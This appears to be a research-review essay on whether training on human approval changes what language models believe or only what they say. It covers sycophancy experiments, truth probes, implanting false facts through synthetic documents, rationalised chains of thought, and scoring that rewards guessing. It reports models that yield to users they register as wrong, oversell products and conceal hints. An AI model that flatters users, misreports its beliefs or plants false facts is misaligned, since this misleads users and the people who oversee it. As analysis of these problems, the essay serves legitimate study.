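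The reply works for what models say. The reward-tilting formula has no term for comfort or friendship, and it predicts more false answers wherever they please raters and go uncorrected. But the hospital example shows that the reply may not extend to what models believe, since a hospital seeking good reviews may prescribe antibiotics for colds even though every doctor there knows they don't work.

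Theories of why people believe what they are rewarded for saying must explain why they don't just pretend. Williams's explanation is that pretending is difficult. It may be easy for a language model that can imitate both a preacher and a geologist, and its raters see only the finished text. Training on approval could therefore lead a model to say what raters like without believing it, even where the same incentive could lead a person to sincere belief.

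Pretence might be harder for a model on questions where it has no accurate answer, and it is unnecessary where all raters make the same mistake. A model could then pick up a false belief that its raters hold for comfort or loyalty, without having either motive. It would be more like a child who believes what the adults around her say than like Kahan's partisan.

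## What experiments show about the beliefs of models trained on approval

Finding out what a model treats as true takes more than reading what it states in its answers. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the model relies on a claim in other tasks where it matters, whether it keeps to the claim when challenged, and whether its internal states for the claim resemble those for ordinary true statements.

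One example is the false claim that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. A model that believed this would use 450°F when writing software for a smart oven, account for the extra heat when estimating a bakery's oven repair costs, and defend the figure if someone disputed it.

These tests help to separate belief from role-play. If a user asks a chatbot to write as a preacher who thinks the earth began in 4004 BC, it can do so for pages and even work out how long after the creation the pyramids were built. But the role depends on the instruction. If someone asks the same chatbot to date a fossil in a new conversation, it will use the geologists' figures. A claim should count as the model's own belief only if it appears across conversations, including those in which nobody has asked for it.

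People don't always meet this standard either. The Pakistani doctor Kahan describes relied on evolutionary theory at work but rejected it at home. A model can also pass one test and fail another, so belief is partly a matter of degree.

### How a probe works

As a language model reads a sentence, each of its layers, of which there may be several dozen, turns the text into a list of thousands of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from those numbers. To build a truth probe, researchers give the model a few hundred statements that they know to be true or false and record the activations at the end of each. They then choose a weight for every number so that the weighted sum, z, is high for true statements and low for false ones. The probe's estimate of the probability that a statement is true is

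1 ÷ (1 + exp(−z)).

A sum of 0 gives 50 percent and a sum of 2 gives 88 percent. The researchers then apply the same weights to new statements. If the probe also classifies these correctly, the activations contain something that correlates with truth.

Researchers disagree about what these probes detect. True statements tend to be more familiar and conventional than false ones, so a probe may have learned to detect familiarity. It may also find information that the model carries but doesn't act on. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring one answer. In two of three models, a probe could identify the hinted answer more than 86 percent of the time, and it remained accurate when the model had chosen a different answer.

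Researchers alter a model's activations and check whether its answers change. If they do, the model probably uses the information in those activations, though it may not use it as a record of what is true.

### Implanting a false fact

Slocum and colleagues tested whether training could make a model believe something false. For each of 24 false claims, they had a language model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, set in a world where the claim was true. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to predict the text. For comparison, they instructed the model to accept each claim, using the most persuasive of 20 prompts.

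The trained models used most of the claims when writing code, working out consequences and making rough estimates. Telling the models that their training had included something false and that they should answer from common sense only slightly reduced their use of the claims. Many also stuck to a claim through a four-turn debate with a second model that pointed out contradictions. Giving a different model, Qwen3-32B, more time to reason made almost no difference.

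Claims that contradict basic science were more fragile. One model learned the false law that gravity weakens with the cube of distance rather than the square. It used this law to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

The persuasive prompts also led the model to use false claims in code and estimates. But it often dropped those claims when challenged, as we would expect if it had only been acting as if it believed them.

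An ordinary truth probe largely missed this difference. For most subjects, it classified the false claim as true and the correct one as false, whether the researchers had trained the model or only prompted it. A truth probe can therefore indicate belief when a model is only following instructions.

Slocum and colleagues also tried a stricter probe on a smaller Llama model. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, then searched for any set of weights that would separate true from false across all subjects, including a subject left out of the search. The probe detected most of the implanted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including every claim about events after the model's original training data ended.

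If the stricter probe flags a claim, that doesn't prove the model disbelieved it. The artificial documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected traces of that style. So the two probes can err in opposite directions, and neither can replace the behavioural tests.

These experiments show that training can change what a model treats as true, especially when the false claim is plausible. The mistakes that raters share, such as the idea that labour-saving machines make a country poorer, are more like the plausible claims than the false law of gravity. But Slocum and colleagues used a form of pre-training, in which the model learned to predict thousands of documents that all assumed the claim. Approval training instead rewards finished answers, which a model can produce without believing them.

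### Rewarding a model for hiding its source

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train one model to believe any claim they placed in a labelled space in its prompt. They counted a success only if the model acted on the claim without mentioning the prompt in its answer or in the reasoning before it. A model that writes "the provided facts state" doesn't count, because it is following an instruction.

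The original model, Qwen3-8B, succeeded 9 percent of the time on simple questions. After training on documents about 10,000 other false claims, it succeeded 86 percent of the time on claims it hadn't seen before. But it gave up these claims more readily than models trained on one claim each, both when a question assumed the truth and when a user pushed back.

Sutradhar and Roger then added a reward for acting on the claim without naming its source. The model mentioned the prompt less often, but it could have earned this reward by learning not to mention it. They accept that training against their measure of belief makes the measure harder to trust. Approval training has the same problem because it can reward a model for sounding convinced.

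To get around this, the researchers used a tool that translates activations from the middle layers into words, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". The original model produced many of these words in response to a false claim. After training, it produced about as few for false claims in the labelled space as for true ones. This is evidence that the model had learned more than to stay silent about false claims. But the researchers also trained it to behave normally when the space was empty, so its state is less like a lasting belief than like that of an actor too absorbed in a part to think of it as fiction.

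### When a user's opinion displaces the right answer

Sycophancy tests directly compare what a model can answer correctly with what it says to please a user. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, asked seven models with about 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) each multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects. Before each question, the user endorsed a wrong answer with a statement like "I believe the right answer is B". The models agreed with the user 63.7 percent of the time on average, ranging from 46.6 to 95.1 percent.

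To see where in the network this happened, Wang and colleagues worked out which answer the model would have given if it had stopped at each layer. They scored each option as

(its score − the lowest score) ÷ (the highest score − the lowest score),

so that the favourite gets 1 and the least favoured option gets 0. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, neither the correct answer nor the user's answer had a clear advantage in the first ten. Between about layers 16 and 19, the correct answer pulled ahead if the user had expressed no opinion. If the user had expressed one, the user's answer pulled ahead instead.

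When the user gave an opinion, the correct answer never established a strong lead at any layer. This fits a model that is persuaded for the length of one question and still answers correctly when nobody has made a suggestion. The title suggests that the model first reaches the correct answer and then overrides it, but the measurements don't show this.

Wang and colleagues also swapped activations between the two conditions, which made the model agree more or less often depending on the direction of the swap. In Llama, they made the swap at the last layer, where the answer is nearly complete, so the result is weaker evidence about belief than it sounds. The 63.7 percent also includes questions that the models would have got wrong anyway. Two of the seven models, OPT and Pythia, had received no approval training, so the effect doesn't depend on such training.

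### Giving up a firm answer

A user's opinion can be evidence, and a model may be right to take some account of it. If it does so sensibly, a suggestion should overturn answers it was unsure of more often than answers it was sure of. Yao and colleagues tested this by measuring how firmly a model held its answer before the user spoke:

firmness = ln(probability of its own answer ÷ probability of the suggested answer).

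Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 0.8 and the suggested answer 0.1. Its firmness is ln(0.8/0.1), or about 2.1. A suggestion that lowers firmness by 1 leaves 1.1, so the model keeps its answer. If the probabilities were 0.5 and 0.3, firmness would be about 0.5, and the same suggestion would change the answer.

When the suggestion came before the question, post-trained models followed it on 12 to 52 percent of the questions they could otherwise answer, mostly those where their firmness was low. When the user made the same suggestion after the model had answered, they followed it on 61 to 100 percent, and for several models firmness made little difference. Each post-trained version of OLMo 2, an open model, gave up all of its firmest answers, while Qwen2.5 Instruct gave up only about a quarter.

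Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model weighing evidence would resist more when it was more certain. It looks more like a change in what the model reports than in what it believes. But Llama 3.1's base model also abandoned about half its answers, regardless of how firm they were, so post-training isn't the only source of the pattern. The experiment recorded only one letter per answer, so it doesn't show whether the model would have used the wrong answer in a later calculation.

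### A signal that the user is wrong

In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) looked for evidence that models detect a user's error while agreeing with it. He studied twelve open models from five developers, the largest with 72 billion parameters, and focused on attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. He ranked the heads by how differently they responded to users with right and wrong opinions about trivia. He then ranked them again, using separate facts, by how differently they responded to true and false statements that no user had endorsed. Between 40 and 87 percent of the top heads appeared on both lists, far more than chance would produce.

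When Pandey switched off the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the rate at which it agreed with users who were wrong rose from 28 to 81 percent. Its accuracy in judging statements barely changed, from 69 to 70 percent. He concludes that the models register the error and agree anyway.

The result supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. Switching off those heads did not make the model worse at judging statements, so its knowledge that a statement is false must also be available elsewhere. The heads seem to help the model act on that knowledge when a user disagrees. Pandey reports the same stability for Qwen3-8B, but that model scored 50 percent both with and without the heads, which is no better than guessing.

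His comparisons of models before and after further training bear more directly on approval. Training greatly changed how often the models agreed with users but left most of the overlap between the two rankings of heads in place. Preference training turned Mistral-7B into the chat model Zephyr, which was 3.6 times as sycophantic, yet the correlation between the rankings was 0.846 before this training and 0.848 after it. Llama 3.1 70B was trained against sycophancy when Meta updated it to version 3.3. Its agreement with wrong users fell from 39 to 3.5 percent, while the number of shared heads among the top 72 fell only from 57 to 51.

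Pandey also tested whether a probe trained to recognise sycophancy could detect other false statements. He measured this with AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, where guessing scores 0.5. Probes scored between 0.83 and 0.85 on three models but 0.61 on a fourth, so a probe that works well on one model may do little better than guessing on another.

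All of this evidence concerns trivia with known answers. When Pandey tested contested opinions that have no factual answer, many of the same heads were active, but they changed the activations in a direction unrelated to the one for factual errors. A model that agrees with a user about a moral or political question may therefore have no error signal to override. This method is least informative about claims on which pre-training left the model undecided, which are also the claims on which its beliefs are most open to change.

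### Before and after training for satisfaction

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after training for user satisfaction. The title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced without regard to whether it is true. The human studies describe Caplan's voter, who believes what she says, and expressive survey respondents, who know their answers are false. Frankfurt's definition adds a speaker who doesn't care whether what they say is true.

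In the experiment, a model acted as a shop assistant for a customer who wanted a product with a particular feature. The model's instructions said that the cheapest product had the feature, said that it lacked it, or gave no information. Llama-3-8b told customers that the product had the feature this often:

| What the instructions said | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| **The product has the feature** | 87.5% | 97.8% |
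| **No information** | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| **The product lacks the feature** | 11.8% | 67.9% |

When the model lacked the information, it told the customer so in 62 percent of cases before training and 10 percent afterward.

To estimate what the model believed, Liang and colleagues asked it about the feature in a separate multiple-choice question and recorded the probability it gave to each answer. They then calculated a "Bullshit Index",

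1 − |r|,

where r is the correlation between that probability and what the model claimed to the customer. The index is 0 if the claims follow the model's beliefs perfectly and 1 if they are unrelated to them. A consistent liar also scores 0, because lying systematically requires keeping track of the truth.

Suppose a model is 90 percent sure that each of 50 products has a feature and 10 percent sure that each of another 50 does. If it claims the feature only for the first 50, r is 1 and the index is 0. If training leads it to claim the feature for 40 of the other 50 as well, r falls to 0.33 and the index rises to 0.67, although the model's beliefs have not changed.

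In the experiment, the index rose by 0.285 after training. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, not more confused about it. This is the most direct evidence so far that approval training changes a model's reports more than its beliefs.

Liang and colleagues measured belief from the model's answers rather than its activations, so training could in principle have distorted that measure too. But those answers differed from what the model told customers, as we would expect if it had learned to oversell without coming to believe its own claims. The cases where the model had no information are harder to interpret, because it had no accurate belief to hide and just learned to make the claim customers would welcome.

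The experiment also leaves the larger question open, because the relevant facts were in the instructions. A model can misreport what it has just read without any change in what it learned about the world. A better test would start with a question that the model is unsure about after pre-training and that raters get wrong in the same way, such as how machines affect employment. After approval training, researchers could use Slocum and colleagues' tests to see whether the model kept making the raters' false claim when challenged and relied on it in economic forecasts that no rater would read.

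### Written reasoning that defends a fixed answer

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers can therefore look for something like the motivated reasoning Kunda described.

Mirtaheri and Belkin asked three small models the same questions with and without a hint. They focused on cases where the model switched to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint and argued for the answer as if it had reached it independently. A probe applied before the model wrote any reasoning could predict these switches about as well as GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, could detect them by reading the full reasoning, so at least part of the outcome was settled before the model began its argument.

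The hints worked least often on algebra problems and most often on common-sense questions. A wrong answer is harder to defend in algebra, so this resembles Kunda's finding that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can justify it. The models may also have been more certain of their algebra.

A planted earlier answer had the largest effect of the three kinds of hint the researchers tried. They made it appear that the model had already chosen an option, then asked it to explain its reasoning. But a model asked to explain an answer may treat the task as arguing for it, as a student does when assigned one side of a debate. An explanation that omits the hint is misleading, but it doesn't show that the model believes the answer.

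Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, rewarded models for certain choices, then told them to follow principles that conflicted with those choices. The models' written reasoning increasingly twisted the principles to justify the rewarded choices. This is closer to what Caplan and Kahan describe than a simple change of answer would be, because the model also produces reasons that might convince a reader. However, written reasoning is still something the model states, so it may not show what the model believes.

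*The Hypocrisy Gap* (2026) tries to measure the distance between a model's written explanation and what a truth probe detects inside the model. On questions where a user pressed for a wrong answer, the measure identified sycophantic responses with an AUROC of 0.73 for a small Gemma model, but its scores of 0.55 for a Qwen model and 0.59 for a Llama model were only slightly better than guessing. Researchers can't yet rely on this measure to tell whether a particular explanation is sincere.

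### Models in the role of partisans

None of these experiments involves anything like Kahan's groups. To get closer, researchers have given models a persona, an instruction to answer as a certain type of person. *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning* (Dash and colleagues, 2025) does this with traits such as political affiliation and gender. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that personas can bias models in ways that resemble motivated reasoning.

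A persona can change how well a model reasons as well as which side it takes. *Bias Runs Deep* (2023) reports that models playing a physically disabled person scored 33 percent lower on reasoning tasks, on average, than the same models playing an able-bodied person. The models could still solve the problems when given a different persona, so they were acting out a prejudice about how a disabled person would perform. Similarly, a model that misreads gun data while playing a conservative may be showing how it expects conservatives to behave. Its errors would then reflect stereotypes in its training data and reveal little about what it believes without a persona.

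Pate and colleagues repeated four studies of political motivated reasoning with ten models, without personas, using the same texts that the human participants had read. In one of the original studies, people read about an American energy law. Those who were warned that they would need to justify their party affiliation ended up closer to their party's position than those who received no warning.

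The models didn't follow the human pattern. The researchers compared the models' average responses with people's across the versions of each study, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking and 0 is no relationship. GPT-4o mini scored 0.53 on the energy law but −0.26 on a study of oil drilling and immigration. No model had a strong positive score on any of the four studies. Several models declined to answer so often that the researchers dropped them from some comparisons, and they dropped Claude 4.5 Haiku from all of them.

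This is what Kahan's theory would predict for someone who belongs to no group. A warning about justifying one's party affiliation has little effect on a model without one. In one study, Pate and colleagues added demographic descriptions for some models, and they report that this didn't change their conclusion. So the results of the persona experiments and the replications don't fully agree, but neither set suggests that approval training has given models a political identity that they protect unprompted.

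In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) suggest that people act much as language models do, by completing a pattern, which blurs the line between role-play and belief. A person in effect answers "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" On this view, being rational means meeting one's community's standards of justification, which vary between communities.

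If this is right, a partisan who finds fault with unwelcome evidence may simply be arguing the way people like her argue. She needn't sense how much an error would harm her, as Caplan's voter does, or how her friends would react if she dissented, as Kahan's partisan does. Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives affect behaviour, but think pattern completion can explain those effects without assuming that people pursue rewards. They argue that both approaches can explain the same facts, and defend theirs largely because it is simpler.

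Their theory suggests that a model with a partisan persona is more like a human partisan than it would otherwise seem, because both would be completing the pattern for a certain kind of person. But the human's pattern is harder to change, because she has her own memories and friends who expect her to stay the same, while a user can remove the model's persona by deleting a line from the prompt.

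## Whether penalties for error on checkable questions improve accuracy on the rest

In Caplan's theory, people who lose money from mistakes on one subject don't become more careful in general, because their standby rationality responds separately to what they stand to lose from error on each subject. For example, an engineer whose miscalculations would make bridges collapse can still hold absurd views about tariffs.

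Developers now train language models heavily on mathematics and computer code, where a program can check the answer. This training adjusts the same numerical settings that the model uses for every subject, so a habit of checking assumptions, learned on algebra problems, might also appear in answers about economics. A bad habit, such as always giving an answer whether or not the model knows one, could spread in the same way. If models instead resembled Caplan's voters, this training would not change their answers about tariffs.

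Checkable answers remove one source of error, the bias of human raters. Shapira and colleagues point out that a reward learned from human ratings will favour agreement if the raters do, whereas a reward that tracks correctness should favour agreement only if it is badly specified. A correct checker avoids rater bias only on the questions it can check.

### Why models guess

Even on checkable questions, the usual scoring favors guessing over abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, examined ten widely used tests of language models and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". A wrong answer on those tests also scores zero, so a model with any chance of being right scores better on average by guessing.

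Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer costs L points. If the model's best answer has a probability p of being right, a guess is worth

p − (1 − p) × L

on average. A model that is 25 percent confident gains 0.25 points by guessing when L is zero. If a wrong answer costs 3 points, the same guess is worth 0.25 − 0.75 × 3, or −2 points. Guessing pays only when p is greater than L ÷ (1 + L), which is 75 percent when L is 3.

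When L, the penalty for a wrong answer, is zero, the scoring still rewards knowledge, because a right answer earns a point that a wrong one doesn't. But a model that lacks the answer can only guess or abstain, and a wrong guess scores the same as abstaining.

A public test differs from a training reward, but Kalai and colleagues argue that test scores still shape models, because developers use them to choose among data, designs and algorithms. The arithmetic applies directly if a developer uses right-or-wrong scoring as the training reward.

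Kalai and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a base model will state some falsehoods even if it learned only from accurate text. For example, if 20 percent of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. It can't work out the birthdays it failed to learn, because no pattern connects a person to a date. Later training could teach the model to say when it doesn't know, but scoring answers only as right or wrong discourages this.

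Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, showed how scoring can discourage developers from using a useful safeguard. They had four models answer 4,326 short factual questions twice and withhold the answer if the two attempts disagreed. For xAI's Grok 4, this cut wrong answers from 47 to 15 percent of the questions, but also cut right answers from 49 to 36 percent. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard, but one who subtracted a point for each error would adopt it, because it raises the score from 0.02 to 0.21 points per question.

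The researchers also told the models how they would score each answer. When Grok 4 was told that an error would score worse than abstaining, its score under the one-point penalty rose from 0.02 to 0.22 without the second attempt. All four models abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, so a model can respond to penalties within a single conversation, somewhat as Caplan expects people to. But they still abstained too little. When the penalty for an error was equivalent to 3 or 9 points, every model scored below zero, which is worse than if it had answered nothing.

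A model that starts abstaining more often may only be expressing uncertainty it already had, without having learned anything new. Many of Bullock and colleagues' survey respondents seem to have done the same when they could earn money by saying "don't know".

### How often current models guess

The company Artificial Analysis tests how often models give a wrong answer when they could have admitted ignorance. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* consists of factual questions about law, health, business and other fields. The "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those it answered partially or not at all.

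In October and November 2026, the rate was 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 percent for its Gemini 4 Carbon, 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second for factual accuracy, so high accuracy evidently doesn't stop a model from guessing when it lacks the answer.

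Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 probably guesses more often still. It answered 68 percent of the questions correctly, the highest share on the page that defines the test, but scored only 46 once the company subtracted a point for each error. It must therefore have been wrong on about 22 percent of the questions, or roughly two-thirds of those it didn't get right. The same arithmetic gives an estimate for Gemini 4 Carbon, and the comparison shows how much the ranking depends on the penalty:

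| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answers** | 68% | about 59% |
| **Wrong answers** | about 22% | about 5% |
| **Score if an error costs nothing** | 68 | 59 |
| **Score if an error costs 1 point** | 46 | 54 |
| **Score if an error costs 3 points** | 2 | 45 |

The last row assumes the models would give the same answers under a harsher rule, though they might abstain more if they knew about the rule.

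The hallucination rate counts both guesses and falsehoods that a model may have learned and states with full confidence. The figures also don't show why the models differ, since developers may penalise errors differently or simply train their models to be more cautious. The rate can change quickly. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it fell from 92 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

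### False theorems

If penalties for error make models harder to mislead, the effect should be clearest in mathematics. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, tested this by asking models to prove false statements. They collected problems from 2025 competitions and had a language model turn each one into a plausible but false theorem, which an International Mathematical Olympiad medallist then checked and refined. In one original problem, the task is to find the difference between the largest and smallest possible areas of a certain hexagon. In the altered version, the task is to prove that the difference is 40, which is false.

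The researchers gave 501 false theorems to eleven models, all released in 2025 and set to reason for as long as they could. GPT-5 did best, offering a proof of the false theorem 28.5 percent of the time, compared with 33.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 70.1 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1. Newer models may do better. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a harder test, BrokenArXiv, which draws its false statements from research papers. It gives no points for a claimed proof and 3 points for explicitly saying that the statement is false.

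Models that solved more of the original problems usually accepted fewer of the false versions. On proof problems, GPT-5 accepted the false version of 21 percent of those it could solve in their original form and 47 percent of those it couldn't. A model that can work out the right answer can more easily notice a user's mistake. This suggests that training on mathematics reduces sycophancy partly by making models better at mathematics, and that improvement wouldn't help them catch a user's mistake about tariffs.

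But being able to solve problems isn't enough to make a model reject false ones. DeepSeek-V3.1 solved almost half of the original problems, about as many as Gemini 2.5 Pro, yet accepted false theorems more often than any other model tested. When told to check that a problem was correct before solving it, DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted false theorems about 36 percent of the time, a drop of 34 percentage points. The model could often find the mistake but didn't look for it unprompted, even in a subject where developers can easily penalise errors.

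One likely reason is that ordinary mathematics problems have answers. A model trained only on problems with true premises is never penalized for accepting them, so it learns to avoid errors in its own working but not to check whether the premises are true.

Sycophancy can't fully explain the results either. In another experiment, Petrov and colleagues edited the conversation so that the model appeared to have proposed the false theorem itself. GPT-5 was largely unaffected, but weaker models accepted the theorem up to 15.6 points more often than when it came from the user.

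Petrov and colleagues also considered whether the models sincerely believed the false theorems. They asked a small model, Qwen3-4B, to prove the opposite of each one, and it tried 97.7 percent of the time. They take this as evidence of sycophancy, since the same model would argue for either side on request. But a model with no opinion about the theorems would do the same, so the experiment shows that Qwen3-4B followed instructions but not whether it treated the theorems as true, false or neither.

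### How far accuracy spreads

*BrokenMath* offers a small test of whether accuracy on easily checked answers spreads to answers that are harder to check. A program can check a numerical answer, but checking a written proof often takes an expert. Petrov and colleagues compared problems of each type that the models found about equally difficult. Most models accepted false theorems more often when the problem called for a proof, by up to 22.5 points for Qwen3-235B. We would expect this if caution learned on numerical answers didn't fully carry over to proofs. But three of the eleven models showed the opposite pattern, including DeepSeek-V3.1, which did 18.3 points worse on numerical answers.

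Even training aimed directly at the problem had little effect. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on about 13,000 examples, mostly of good responses to false theorems, and then tested it on the 501 new false theorems. It accepted 50.9 percent of them, down from 55.5 percent before training. Each figure has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the true improvement may have been very small. If training on false theorems barely helps with other false theorems, we shouldn't assume that it helps with economics. However, this was one small model, and it was trained to imitate good responses rather than penalized for bad ones.

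The evidence is thinnest on questions that nobody can check, which matter most here. *BrokenMath* compares finished models, which differ in many ways besides how much checkable training they received. Petrov and colleagues also cite a 2025 benchmark by Polina Kirichenko and others, whose title includes the finding that "reasoning LLMs fail on unanswerable questions". We would expect such failures if training on problems that always have an answer teaches models to always produce one, in which case models would carry a habit of guessing from mathematics into other subjects.

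Researchers could test whether penalties on checkable questions improve other answers by training two copies of a model on the same mathematics problems, some of them unanswerable. One copy would receive right-or-wrong scores, while the other would lose points for errors but not for admitting ignorance. Researchers could then ask both for forecasts about unemployment or elections, with a user pressing for a particular answer. They couldn't check these forecasts during training, but could do so a year later. If the second copy gave more accurate probabilities and yielded less to the user's pressure, the penalties would have improved its answers beyond mathematics. The test would still provide little evidence about questions that can never be checked, such as whether there is an afterlife.

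### Rewarding honesty without an answer key

Developers could instead try to reward honesty directly on questions they can't check. Economists have long studied peer prediction, which scores a person's answer by comparing it with what other people say. One version, the Bayesian truth serum, dates from a 2004 paper by Drazen Prelec. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used it to train a language model, treating separate responses from the same model as the group of people. The training works as follows:

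1. The model receives a true-or-false question together with the user's opinion, and writes a group of responses.
2. Each response contains an answer and a prediction of what percentage of the group will answer "true".
3. Each answer earns ln(actual share ÷ predicted share), where the actual share is the proportion of the group that gave it and the predicted share is an average of the group's predictions. The score is positive if the answer is more common than predicted.
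4. Each response loses points if its own prediction was inaccurate.
5. The training algorithm makes the responses with higher scores more likely.

Suppose a user wrongly says that a statement is true, and the model writes ten responses. Each response predicts that 70 percent of the ten will agree with the user, but only six do. The answer "true" scores ln(0.6/0.7), or −0.15, and "false" scores ln(0.4/0.3), or 0.29. All ten responses get the same small penalty for inaccuracy because they made the same prediction. Training therefore favours "false", whereas a reward for agreeing with the majority would have favoured the flattering answer, "true".

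A person's own opinion is a clue to what other people think, and the method relies on this. Someone who privately thinks the statement is false should expect more people to say "false" than someone who thinks it is true would. She should therefore expect her real opinion to be more common than the group predicts, which gives her a reason to report it. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that, in very large groups and under their assumptions about how models behave, a sycophantic response earns less on average than an honest one.

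In the main experiment, the share of answers the model changed under pressure from the user fell from 23 to 4 percent, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80 to 93 percent. These results were about as good as those from training on the correct answers, but the method needed considerably more computing power than the rival methods that used those answers.

The reason for the improvement is less clear. Mytsyk and colleagues tried three other peer-prediction methods. Peer Truth Serum reduced sycophancy without asking for predictions, while two versions of Robust BTS did not. The methods that worked give rarer answers a higher reward, and the researchers conjecture that this matters more than whether honesty is the best strategy in theory. If pressure from a user makes the flattering answer common, rewarding rarity will discourage that answer even when it is true. The main experiment also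 used factual questions with known answers, so the results don't establish that the method works on questions nobody can check.

The score doesn't depend on whether an answer is true. Suppose that eight of ten responses say that labour-saving machines make a country poorer, and the group predicted that seven would. Each mistaken response earns ln(0.8/0.7), or 0.13, while each of the two accurate responses earns ln(0.2/0.3), or −0.41. A misconception can therefore score well if it is more common than predicted. This weakens an argument by Mytsyk and colleagues, who cite a 2026 warning by Denisov-Blanch and others that relying on consensus can amplify shared misconceptions as a reason to reward surprising answers over merely popular ones.

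The truth serum is designed to make a model report what it believes, whether or not that is correct. It would therefore be most useful if approval training mainly teaches models to say things they don't believe, as Liang and colleagues' experiment with the shop assistant suggests. If a model has instead absorbed a false belief that its raters share, the truth serum could reward it for stating that belief.
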